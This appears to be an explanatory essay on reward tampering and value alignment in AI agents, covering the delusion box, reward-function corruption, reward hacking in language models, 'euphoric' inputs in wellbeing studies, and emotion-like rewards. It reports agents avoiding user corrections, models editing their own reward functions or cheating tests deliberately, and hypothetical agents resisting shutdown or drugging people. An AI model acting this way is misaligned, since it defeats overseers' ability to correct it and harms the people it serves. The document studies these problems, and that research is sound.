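Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave four idealised agents a "delusion box", a program that alters observations before they reach the agent, and let each agent write the program. They based the agents on AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power.

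The reinforcement learner receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1, the maximum, on every step. It does this because its average reward without the box is below 1. A goal-seeking agent also uses the box, because its goal is to observe a certain result and the box can show it that result. Giving an agent a goal instead of a reward therefore does not stop it from using the box if the goal is an observation.

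The other two agents have goals involving information. One tries to predict its observations correctly and uses the box because the box's output is easier to predict than the world. The other seeks knowledge, and Ring and Orseau argue that it will not use the box consistently. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that this agent may prefer the real world if it can't predict the world and the box can't generate truly random observations. If the box could generate them, the agent might keep watching it, as curious agents kept watching the television showing static.

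These arguments are not complete proofs, although Ring and Orseau wrote them formally, as Bill Hibbard points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). A real robot also has a reason not to blind itself, because it needs its camera to avoid the stairs. Everitt and colleagues note that this deterrent disappears if the reward function has its own sensors, separate from the ones the agent steers by. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models a similar case, in which the agent corrupts only the reward:

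observed reward = d(true reward)

Here d is a "self-delusion function" that depends on the state of the world. If the robot has rigged its reward sensor to always report 1, d turns every reward into 1, but the robot can still see the stairs.

### Optimising the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues separate two kinds of tampering. An agent can change the reward function, which is the program that computes its reward, or it can change the information that the program receives. They illustrate the first kind with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward on each step is

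reward = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

where a and b are each +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds, but the program starts out rewarding rocks by mistake. A user stands near the agent and corrects both numbers if the agent walks past. The agent can also flip either number by stepping on a certain tile. An ordinary reinforcement learner that plays optimally sets both numbers to +1 and collects everything.

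The remedy goes back to a 2007 proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber for programs that can rewrite themselves. At each step, the agent simulates possible futures and scores all of them with its current reward function. This is the present-evaluator design, which Everitt and colleagues call current-reward-function optimisation. Flipping the numbers no longer helps the agent, because it doesn't use the flipped numbers to score its plans.

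But the agent's reward function may change later, and its behaviour will change with it. Suppose the delivery robot's evaluator mistakenly gives 8 for leaving a parcel at any door, and the designers plan to correct this tonight. Without the correction, the robot will leave ten parcels a day, for a total of 80 by its present evaluator. After the correction, it will take the time to find the right person and deliver only six, for a total of 48 by the present evaluator. A robot that takes this into account has a reason to avoid the correction.

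The designers can instead have the robot plan as if it would always optimise its present function. It then predicts 80 with or without the correction, so it has no reason to avoid the correction or seek it out. If driving to the update station takes as long as one delivery, the robot skips the trip.

In the grid, the optimal agents behave as follows:

| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
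| Maximises the reward it will receive | Sets both numbers to +1 and gathers rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current function and allows for later changes | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Uses its current function and ignores later changes | Doesn't avoid the user, and gathers diamonds |
| Treats corrections as evidence of what the user wants | Goes straight to the user and gathers diamonds |

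Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two current-function designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let people change it. Designers may make this choice unintentionally when they pick a learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues report that some variants of SARSA may naturally take later changes to the reward function into account, while Q-learning may ignore them.

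Unlike the other agents, the one in the last row has a reason to learn what the user wants. But it could pursue that information too forcefully, for instance by interrogating the user. It also relies on assumptions about how people's corrections relate to their wishes, and if those are wrong, it may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

These results come from diagrams of cause and effect. If no path leads from the agent's action through its reward function to the quantity it maximises, the agent has no incentive to tamper with that function. This conclusion holds only if the diagram is accurate. For example, Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If others could inspect the function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent would cooperate.

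### When the evaluator reads a sensor

Keeping the robot's present evaluator doesn't prevent the robot from rigging its sensor. If the evaluator gives points whenever the sensor reads "delivered", it also gives full marks to a future in which the sensor is rigged to read "delivered". The score of 1 in the first table depends on an evaluator that scores futures by whether parcels will reach people, not by what the sensor will read.

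Everitt and colleagues show the problem in another version of the grid, where the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, which they compare to taping pictures to a camera lens. Hibbard's remedy is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its latest observation. An agent that has taped a picture to its lens can remember that it did, so its estimate of the number of real diamonds needn't change.

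This works only if the reward function reads the agent's beliefs correctly. That is hard in a neural network, where researchers looking for a signal of success found one that also responded to variable names. The agent also needs an accurate model of the world. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this but argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler ways to fail, such as trying to dry its hair with a pistol.

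LeCun's design contains both kinds of prediction. Applying the fixed intrinsic cost to predicted states resembles the present-evaluator design, but the critic learns from the discomfort the agent has recorded. If the robot once recorded little discomfort because mud covered its collision sensor, the critic may learn that driving with a muddy sensor causes little discomfort, even though the intrinsic cost is fixed.

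Even with perfect sensors and beliefs, the evaluator may reward the wrong thing. The robot that leaves parcels at any door, for example, earns its reward without tampering with anything. Everitt and colleagues say their designs leave open how to specify a good reward function.

### Does training make an agent seek reward?

The agents above maximise reward because their designers built them that way. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that training an agent with rewards doesn't usually make reward its aim. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both.

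Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press makes the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it, more likely to run again. None of those computations involved seeking the button, so the training doesn't strengthen button-seeking. The robot may later work out what the button does, and could then predict that pressing it would train it to press buttons and leave rubbish on the floor, which is a bad result by its present goals. Turner's account therefore implies that training can produce something like the present-evaluator design without anyone planning it.

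Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but that alone doesn't prove that an agent will seek reward. Turner argues that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot's goal is the only red object in the room, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet most people don't make that their main aim. Turner's argument depends on reward and task success going together. Once an agent tampers with its reward during training, it can get reward without doing the task, and selection favours tampering.

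A single accident may be enough to make an agent prefer the signal to the outcome. Suppose the delivery robot estimates the value of delivering at 8 and of altering the sensor at 0. If it bumps the sensor by chance and receives a reward of 100, a learning rate of one half raises its estimate for altering the sensor to 50, and it will prefer that to delivering. If it never bumps the sensor, the estimate stays at 0. The theorems guaranteeing that algorithms such as Q-learning find the best policy assume that the agent keeps trying every action, which would include altering the sensor. Turner replies that no sensible agent would explore this way, just as a person needn't try cocaine, and advises keeping the button away from a robot until it can predict the button's effects.

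The argument is also weaker for agents that plan. Turner added a note in 2023 saying that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour without simulating the future. He accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, because it is defined as maximising reward. A planner that searches for the highest predicted signal is closer to AIXI than to the rubbish robot, so its designers have to make sure it predicts outcomes instead.

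Language models are a further exception because they learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. That training can then strengthen computations about reward. Turner concedes this in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

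He distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model that writes the test answers into a program may be aiming to pass the tests without caring about the reward for passing. He cites an Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which researchers gradually led a model towards editing its own reward function. The model did so in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. This counts against strong reward-seeking in that model, but the model was an early one.

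Other evidence is less reassuring. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that models used to find such cheats by accident, but recent ones often reason about how people will evaluate them and then cheat on purpose. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that, on one task, the rate of reward hacking was 80 per cent with the original prompt, 70 per cent with a request not to reward hack, and 95 per cent with a request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

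Deliberate cheating doesn't show whether a model aims to pass tests or to get reward, since either aim would lead it to write the same code. Turner's definition suggests a better test, in which the model must choose between completing the task without reward and getting the reward without completing the task.

### Wellbeing scores in 56 models

Researchers can test whether a model's signals of wellbeing go up when nothing else has improved, whatever the model aims for. Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety did this with language models in *AI Wellbeing*. They define functional wellbeing as the behaviour that would indicate good or bad welfare in a being with clear moral status, and they take no position on whether the models are conscious. They tested 56 models, according to the center's *New Research on AI Wellbeing*.

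To measure functional wellbeing, Ren and colleagues had models choose between pairs of experiences, such as helping to write a medical school acceptance letter or helping to fabricate an insurance claim, and computed a score for each experience from the choices. They also asked models to choose between states of the world and to rate their own wellbeing, and gave them a tool for ending a conversation. These measures agree more closely in larger models. Random imitation of human feelings would not explain that, but a larger model may just be better at playing one character consistently.

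They also report a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones. Choices between pairs can't establish a zero by themselves because adding a constant to every score changes none of the choices, as with rewards in an endless task. The zero needs some other basis, and the tool for ending conversations helps provide one. Models used it significantly more often in conversations with very negative scores, and larger models did so more than smaller ones.

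For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a user's happy personal news scored +2.30, debugging code +0.70 and tedious tasks −0.33. A user in crisis scored −1.34, and a user trying to get round the model's safety rules scored −1.63, the lowest of all. The study also ranked models by the share of 500 realistic conversations that were not clearly negative for them. *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the smaller model scored higher than the larger one in every family tested. Ren suggested that larger models may register rudeness more acutely and find tedious tasks more boring.

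### Noise that outranks a cure for cancer

Ren and colleagues then searched for inputs that models would prefer to everything else, which they call euphorics. For text, they used reinforcement learning to train a generator. One generated text describes sunlight through leaves, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. For images, they started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the model's preference. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the study, reports that one image's score for the open model Qwen 2.5 VL 72B began near −2, passed that of the best natural image after about 75 steps, and levelled off near +4.5. People see coloured static in such images, while models describe kittens, baby pandas and smiling faces.

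Models ranked these images above 97 to 100 per cent of 644 written descriptions, including "cancer is cured" and "world hunger ends". In settings the study calls contrived, models also chose a euphoric text over saving a human life.

Another experiment tested whether models would keep returning to the images. A model chose repeatedly among four unlabelled options, which led to euphoric images, pleasant natural images, unpleasant natural images and images optimised to be as bad as possible. It had to try each option once and could then choose freely.

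| Model | Share of 100 rounds in which it chose the euphoric option |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 32B | 61% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 82% |

The images did not noticeably reduce performance on five standard tests covering knowledge, mathematics, conversation, following instructions and programming, so confusion doesn't explain the preference well. The search used only choices between pairs, but the models' ratings of their own wellbeing also rose, from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and their writing became more cheerful. In a fixed set of conversations, the share that were not clearly negative rose from 79.3 to 96.3 per cent, so the signal improved even though the users' problems and requests stayed the same.

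An agent that chose actions by such a score would have an incentive to show itself static. Optimising the current reward function would remove the incentive to change the evaluator, but not the incentive to find inputs that the evaluator already overrates, such as static. A search across many images finds these errors for the same reason that a planner comparing many routes tends to pick one that its critic has misjudged.

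The comparison with a cure for cancer is weaker evidence than it sounds. The models compared an image with a sentence about a cure, and no patient's treatment depended on the answer. The images also ranked above nearly everything because Ren and colleagues had searched for images that would. The repeated choices are better evidence, since the models had to learn what each option led to. The changes in self-ratings and tone are harder to interpret, because a model that "sees" kittens and smiling faces might well write cheerfully about them without evaluating its own situation any differently.

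Models are also unlikely to come across such images by accident. An image optimised for one model had little or no effect on another, so each model needs its own search. And a model that can use a good signal may not do so. Berg and Kaiser's model, for example, regularly removed negative steering but didn't clearly choose positive steering.

A person who wants to manipulate a model could still run the search. Ren and colleagues found that models complied with unsafe requests more often when offered euphoric images as a reward than when threatened with unpleasant ones. The effect was usually no more than 10 percentage points, and in most cases below 5.

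### What the wellbeing scores measure

We would expect a low score for attempts to get round safety rules from a model trained to refuse them. *AI Welfare Is (Frankfurtian) Bullshit* (2026), by Xiao and colleagues, develops this into a general objection. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for what people say without caring whether it is true. The same training produces both the model and the behaviour that researchers take as evidence of its welfare, so a developer can create or suppress the evidence by changing the training. If a developer exaggerates a model's abilities, its failures in use eventually reveal this, but Xiao and colleagues argue that nothing comparable would expose a mistaken welfare score.

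Jhaveri and colleagues reply that functional welfare needs only to explain and predict behaviour, and anyone can check whether it does. They also criticise Ren's definition for not specifying which of the many welfare-like behaviours matter. They propose that several measures should rise and fall together, that the supposed state should predict behaviour in new settings, and that training which shifts the state should change more than the model's tone.

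Their results on Gemma 3 27B meet the first of these standards only in part. When they rejected the model's answers to impossible puzzles, another model judged its final replies to be much more frustrated than those in matched conversations without rejection (5.8 against 3.1 out of 10), but the internal measure of frustration did not change significantly. After a neutral turn, the judged frustration disappeared, but the model's own ratings of its negative feelings stayed high. Unlike the judged frustration, the internal measures predicted rule-breaking, so a designer who tracked only the model's tone would have missed the more useful signal.

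Agreement among measures would not show whose wellbeing they describe. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, told Gioino that it is unclear whether a model expresses its own feelings or represents what a helpful assistant would feel. This uncertainty matters more for welfare than for wireheading, because if the score guides what a model does, someone can exploit it whether it belongs to the model or to a character.

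Developers can also push a score up by accident while trying to improve a model. Jhaveri and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma to have a joyful character and another on calm, worked solutions that included practice in finding mistakes. The joyful training reduced frustration after rejection by 2.1 points, compared with 1.8 for the calm training, and it also reduced rule-breaking more. But the joyful copy caught only 24.5 per cent of the errors the team had planted, compared with 40.5 per cent for the original model. It also repaired faulty reasoning less often than the original, while the calm copy repaired it more often.

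## Would emotion-like rewards make an agent share human values?

If nobody could tamper with the delivery robot's signals, and it reliably kept its charge, temperature and workload at comfortable levels, it would look after itself well. Whether it also looked after others would depend on what else its designers had put into the reward. Some researchers hope that a richer set of emotion-like rewards would be enough to make it do so, since human kindness seems to have developed from something similar.

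### Values that grow out of feelings

The online essay *Emotions = Reward Functions* most directly expresses the hope that emotion-like rewards would make an agent share human values. In its account, people are born with emotional responses, called affects, but an infant has no views about honesty. Infants learn to value whatever goes with good feelings, and later values build on those first ones. Adults can also base a value on other values or on knowledge, but the essay holds that the chain always starts with an affect. Engineers who wrote the same affects into a reward function might therefore get an agent that forms values as people do. The agent might also have human biases, such as learning about social interaction more readily than about other things.

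The essay's best argument is that affects can guide an agent from its first day, before it can understand instructions. Designers can't tell a new agent not to kill humans, because it has no concept of "human", "kill" or even "not" until it has had a lot of experience, and by then it may already have other goals. This matters less for language models, which learn such concepts from text before anyone trains them to act. The essay's evidence is also thin. Its author looked for support in studies of brain damage and birth defects, found nothing conclusive, and asks for experiments that compare agents with different sets of affects.

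Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, defines human values as concepts that a person comes to value for their own sake because they group together situations in which she has been rewarded. He suggests that the brain marks these concepts with good or bad feelings, which partly serve as the value function V(s). For example, someone who was assaulted on a particular street may come to fear the thought of walking there. Such fears can spread to anything that might lead to the feared situation, much as a critic passes a low value back to earlier states.

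Sotala prefers this to the economist's approach of treating values as a ranking of choices, because a ranking leaves out the reasons for the choices. In a test called Less Is More, children receive whichever tray of treats they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get the one with two, although they understand the rule. Their choices alone would suggest that they prefer fewer treats. Reasons also matter when the world changes. American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land, so the invention of the aeroplane raised the question of whether flying over it was trespassing. Answering that requires knowing why people value owning land, not just that they preferred the old rule.

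Sotala's machine would model a person's feelings, which is different from having similar feelings itself. It would learn what rewards her and which concepts she feels good or bad about, then rank outcomes accordingly. It would also judge its own methods by her values, so it wouldn't rewrite her brain to make her easier to please if she would object. But Sotala suggests that when her values conflict, the machine might nudge her towards whichever resolution is easiest to satisfy, if her present values allow it. This safeguard is weak, because a machine that is good at nudging people may also be good at getting their permission. Sotala acknowledges that his account is not yet specific enough to make new predictions.

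### Knowing what others feel

A machine could know exactly what people feel without caring about them. Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of brain-like AI, illustrates this in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). If you see Ahmed queue for ice cream and get some, you learn how to get ice cream. You will join the queue only if you like ice cream, and seeing Ahmed get some doesn't make you want him to have it. The language models that read about Maya's visits to two zones may have used her experience in the same way, and the experiment didn't test whether they would do anything for her.

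Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy arises naturally from learned reward models, without evolving separately for its social benefits. If an agent has learned that its own pain is bad, it may judge somebody else's pain to be bad too because the two situations are similar. Byrnes's reply, *Against empathy-by-default*, points out that people easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta.

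Byrnes's reply is convincing for an agent that keeps learning, because its concern for others will last only if something keeps rewarding it. Suppose the robot's critic gives −5 to a collision that damages the robot, and −2 to the sight of another robot colliding, because the two look alike. Seeing the other collision never leads to a penalty, so with a learning rate of one half, the −2 estimate shrinks to −1, then −0.5, then −0.25.

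LeCun's design would include emotion-like rewards. Its intrinsic cost has social terms, such as pleasure at the joy of people nearby, alongside selfish ones, such as hunger. He expects agents built this way to be both controllable and empathetic. In his 2023 response, *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes argues that the selfish terms make agents harder to control and that nobody knows how to write the social ones.

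If a robot's selfish reward terms make it dislike an empty battery, and it realises that people might refuse to recharge it, it has a reason to charm them or to find a way to recharge without permission. Terms for pain and curiosity create similar incentives. Removing the selfish terms wouldn't solve the problem, since an agent may need curiosity to learn, and even an agent that only wants to design a better solar cell benefits from more control. Treating the machine well wouldn't be enough either, because an agent with no built-in kindness would treat people well in return only while that served its other goals.

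This is close to Bostrom's argument about survival, and set points weaken the incentive in the same way. Selfish rewards therefore don't have to make the robot seek power, but they don't give it any reason to be kind.

### A learned score for kindness

LeCun describes the social terms in only a few phrases, so Byrnes guesses how engineers might build them. They would show people video from the robot's cameras and ask them to rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions:

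- Is the robot interacting with people?
- Are people nearby feeling joy?
- Is the robot in human company?
- Is someone praising it?
- Is someone in pain?

The engineers would add up the ratings, counting pain as negative, and train a neural network to predict the total for any frame. They would then freeze the network and make it part of the intrinsic cost.

Byrnes imagines a powerful agent that straps people to beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin until they are so delirious that they thank it for continuing. The network might give this scene the highest scores for company, joy and praise, and the lowest score for pain. He expects some failure of this general kind, though he doesn't claim that an agent would do exactly this.

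His reason is that two learned parts would have to work in situations unlike any they were trained on. The frozen network has to score unfamiliar scenes, and the critic has to predict those scores for untried plans. Planning makes mistakes more likely, because a search for high scores also finds plans that the network or the critic has misjudged, just as a search found the images of static that language models overrated.

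One reader replied that LeCun's intrinsic cost receives the world model's description of the scene rather than raw video, and that this description might represent a person's distress more directly. Byrnes accepted that this could help, but saw two new problems. People would have to label descriptions written in the network's own code, which they can't read. And the descriptions would change as the world model learned, although LeCun wants the cost to stay fixed. Another reader suggested using separate networks to translate the descriptions into text, and letting the world model change only between versions of the machine. The descriptions would then change less, but a robot whose world model was updated so rarely would take a long time to adjust to a new building.

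Byrnes agrees that LeCun's approach might work in principle. Some people are kind, so a reward system that leads to kindness presumably exists in their brains. But he objects that nobody has worked out what that system is.

### Rewarding machines for human happiness

In *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard suggested making an agent's reward depend on people's well-being instead of its own. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as innate emotions, so that human happiness was their reward.

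Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a powerful machine could get this reward by filling the universe with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions better than people do, and that tiny pictures would not fool it. This is a fair answer about the pictures, but it doesn't cover people on heroin, whose smiles and voices are real. He later proposed computing reward from an agent's beliefs about the world, which would let the machine take into account that it had drugged them. The designers would still have to decide whether drugged contentment counts as happiness.

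In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton propose letting the user help decide what an agent is rewarded for. The agent would learn mainly from its own experience, with rewards based on real-world measurements such as exam results, energy use or heart rate. A neural network would choose and combine these measurements to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user would then say how satisfied they were, and the network would use that feedback to adjust the reward.

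This resembles the two-level agent of Liu and colleagues, except that the top goal is a person's satisfaction rather than the agent's survival. Its main advantage over Hibbard's scheme is that people can correct it. If the delivery robot is rewarded for speed and keeps startling people, they can complain, and the network can give speed less weight. On a podcast, Silver suggested that a system aiming at human well-being would notice people's distress and change course before it covered the world in paperclips. He also said that he didn't claim to have the answers, and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

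Byrnes responds that an agent could earn the reward without helping the user. It could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, drug the user to increase their hours of sleep, or force them to exercise. Feedback doesn't rule these out, because an agent that can force someone to exercise can also force them to say they are satisfied. He argues that choosing between many combinations of measures doesn't help if every combination leads to something terrible when a powerful agent pursues it.

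Byrnes's examples don't prove that every combination would be terrible, and a lot depends on how powerful the agent is. He thinks trial and error works well for now, since designers can notice a problem, switch the agent off and change the reward. He expects this to fail once agents can foresee the correction and plan around it. Rewarding only the next hour's fitness would give the agent less reason to resist correction, but it would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

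One reader was more hopeful and argued that companies would have to solve much of this problem anyway, because an agent that cheats on its tests is not very useful. Byrnes replied that an owner could press a reward button only after the money had arrived in the bank. The agent would learn to make money without caring about anyone, and this would work until it could take the button. Commercial success is therefore weak evidence of shared values, since owners check the results they pay for but may never see how the agent treated other people along the way.

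### Sympathy and approval

A penalty for lying really penalizes getting caught, since an undetected lie doesn't trigger it. Byrnes uses this example in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) to show why good motives are hard to reward. He thinks the human brain partly avoids the problem by rewarding thoughts as well as events. *Reward Function Design*, his companion piece, gives the example of someone who sees a big spider, closes their eyes, and doesn't relax because they still believe the spider is there.

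An engineer could imitate this by making the reward depend on an agent's internal activity, which researchers already examine for signals in language models. Planning a lie could then reduce the reward even if nobody found out. But the measurement would have to be accurate, and the agent might learn to plan lies in ways that escape detection.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposed a brain circuit that could produce human social drives. *Social drives 1* (2025) divides its rewards into four kinds:

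| | They aren't thinking about me | They are thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: I enjoy their happiness | Approval: I enjoy their good opinion of me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: I enjoy their suffering | Provocation: I enjoy picking a fight |

The circuit is a hypothesis, and as far as Byrnes knows, nobody has yet identified the brain cells that would distinguish friends from enemies. One reader objected that people can feel real compassion for an injured enemy soldier. Byrnes has suggested that someone can seem like a friend one moment and an enemy the next, depending on what we pay attention to, which might explain such cases. He would leave the two rewards for enemies out of a machine, or at least keep them very weak.

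A less obvious drawback of sympathy is that it makes suffering unpleasant to watch. Helping can end the unpleasantness, but so can looking away, or deciding that the sufferer deserves it or doesn't count as a person. In the comments on *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes compares this with litter in a park. You might pick up a single piece, but if the ground is covered in it, you go somewhere else.

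Suppose the delivery robot finds someone who has fallen in the corridor. The numbers are invented:

| Plan | Distress the robot will see | Distress the person will suffer | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and call for help | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Leave by another corridor | 1 | 10 | 1 |

Suppose a robot can stay with a distressed person or leave, and it chooses the option with the lower score. If it minimises the distress it sees, plus effort, staying scores 6 and leaving scores 2, so it leaves. If its designers double the weight on distress to make it more sympathetic, the scores become 10 and 3, which favours leaving even more. A robot that minimises the distress the person will suffer scores 6 for staying and 11 for leaving, so it stays.

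Even an agent that cares about people's real distress might sedate them, or put them in a pleasant simulation against their will. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes suggests that a desire for approval could counteract this. People often imagine how they look to someone they admire, and over time they come to take pride in being honest or respecting others' wishes. An agent with similar pride might refuse to drug people even if the drugs would make them happier.

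Byrnes argues that sympathy must be strong enough to matter but not so strong that it overrides everything else. But there may be no single strength that works everywhere, as Prasad found with penalties in different grid worlds.

An agent that seeks approval can also learn to flatter. Byrnes thinks it would learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, because people react to how it comes across. He would therefore start from a different drive, a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. An agent with this drive might admire others who share it, then take pride in finding out the truth and telling people, even when they don't want to hear it. He admits this agent sounds much like him. He also says he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but that the alternatives seem worse.

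One difficulty is deciding when to stop training the agent's sense of good and bad. If training continues, the agent will eventually learn to exploit mistakes in its training labels. If training stops, what it has learned may no longer fit once new technology or new ideas have changed how it understands the world. Byrnes leans towards continuing, and hopes the agent would then protect its own good values.

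### How far people are a guide

People are the best evidence that innate rewards can lead to concern for others, but they have much the same set of drives whether they grow up kind or cruel. Byrnes attributes the differences between adults in the same culture mainly to how strong each drive is, citing research on heritability. If he is right, designers will need to get the strength of each drive right as well as copy the list of drives. He plans to study differences in human personality for this reason.

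Culture also shapes human values. Sotala draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's suggestion that people may permanently absorb the moral norms of the group they live among between the ages of about 9 and 15. A machine that learned at high speed without a body, a family or friends would miss this. Byrnes accepts that making a nice human might require a human upbringing.

People also developed their social feelings among others of roughly equal power, who could punish them for lying or bullying. *Alignment is social* describes the fundamental alignment problem of human societies as getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others. To the extent that societies solve this problem through rules and reputation, people's good behaviour is poor evidence that their drives are good. A machine much more powerful than the people around it might have the same drives as humans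 but far less reason to behave well.

Byrnes argues both sides of this question. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed, which suggests that his honesty depends on the risk. But he also worries about lying to people who wouldn't much mind, and he is happy to disagree openly with people who will think less of him for it, so pride in honesty seems to motivate him apart from any fear of being caught. His other example is Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. One hand-picked leader is weak evidence, especially since Lee still depended on other people. Byrnes concludes that kindness can survive a large difference in power, but only if the drives are set up in the right way.

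People have also had little ability to rewrite their own drives. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant, because they want to stay sober more than they want to enjoy a drink. This is encouraging because they are using a considered value to change a drive. But a machine might be able to edit any of its drives, including sympathy. If it judged the change by its present values, strong concern for others would give it a reason to keep its sympathy, but if that concern were weak, it might remove sympathy that was slowing its progress toward another goal.

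An agent may not need to share human values to be safe. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an agent's motives only have to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets. A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 notes suggests making agents averse to risk, so they prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over. Byrnes replies that such an agent might collect the payment by giving advice that only sounds good. Both approaches are less demanding than copying human kindness, but neither would make the agent care about anyone.

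### An experiment on concern for others

Researchers have begun to test whether affective rewards lead simulated agents to help each other. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man trained agents to keep their own internal states in balance. The agents did not learn to help when they could only observe a partner's state. They helped only when the partner's distress also disturbed their own.

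This fits Byrnes's view that knowing about others' feelings isn't enough. But it doesn't show whether the agents would still help if they had an easier way to increase their reward, such as cutting the connection to their partner. A stronger experiment would give each simulated partner a true level of well-being that the experimenters could read but the agent couldn't. Some agents would be rewarded only for meeting their own needs, some would also be penalised when they detected their partner's distress, and others would be rewarded according to their estimate of the partner's well-being. A control group would get the same social rewards at scrambled times, as in Prasad's test of anxiety.

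After training, the experimenters would put the agents in new situations where helping took effort and there was an easier way to get the reward:

| New situation | If the agent only manages its own signals | If it is concerned for its partner |
|---|---|---|
| It can leave the room | It leaves | It stays and helps |
| It can turn off the partner's alarm | It turns off the alarm | It deals with the cause |
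| It can drug the partner to look content | It uses the drug | It deals with the cause |
| The partner needs something the agent dislikes | It gives what it would want itself | It gives what the partner needs |
| It will never see the result | It doesn't help | It helps anyway |
| It can delete its social reward | It deletes the reward if helping takes effort | It keeps the reward |

The experimenters would measure success by the partner's true well-being and choose the situations before seeing any results. They would also need many training runs in different worlds, because the same rewards can produce different agents.

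Failure would be easier to interpret than success. If agents with a given set of rewards regularly turned off the alarm, those rewards would not be enough to produce concern. If the agents passed, they would have shown concern only in a small world where the experimenters had defined well-being, and a more capable agent might pass because it recognised that it was being tested. The experimenters could also make the agent gradually stronger than its partners, until the partners could no longer punish it or refuse to cooperate. If it then helped them less, its earlier kindness probably depended on what they could do in return.
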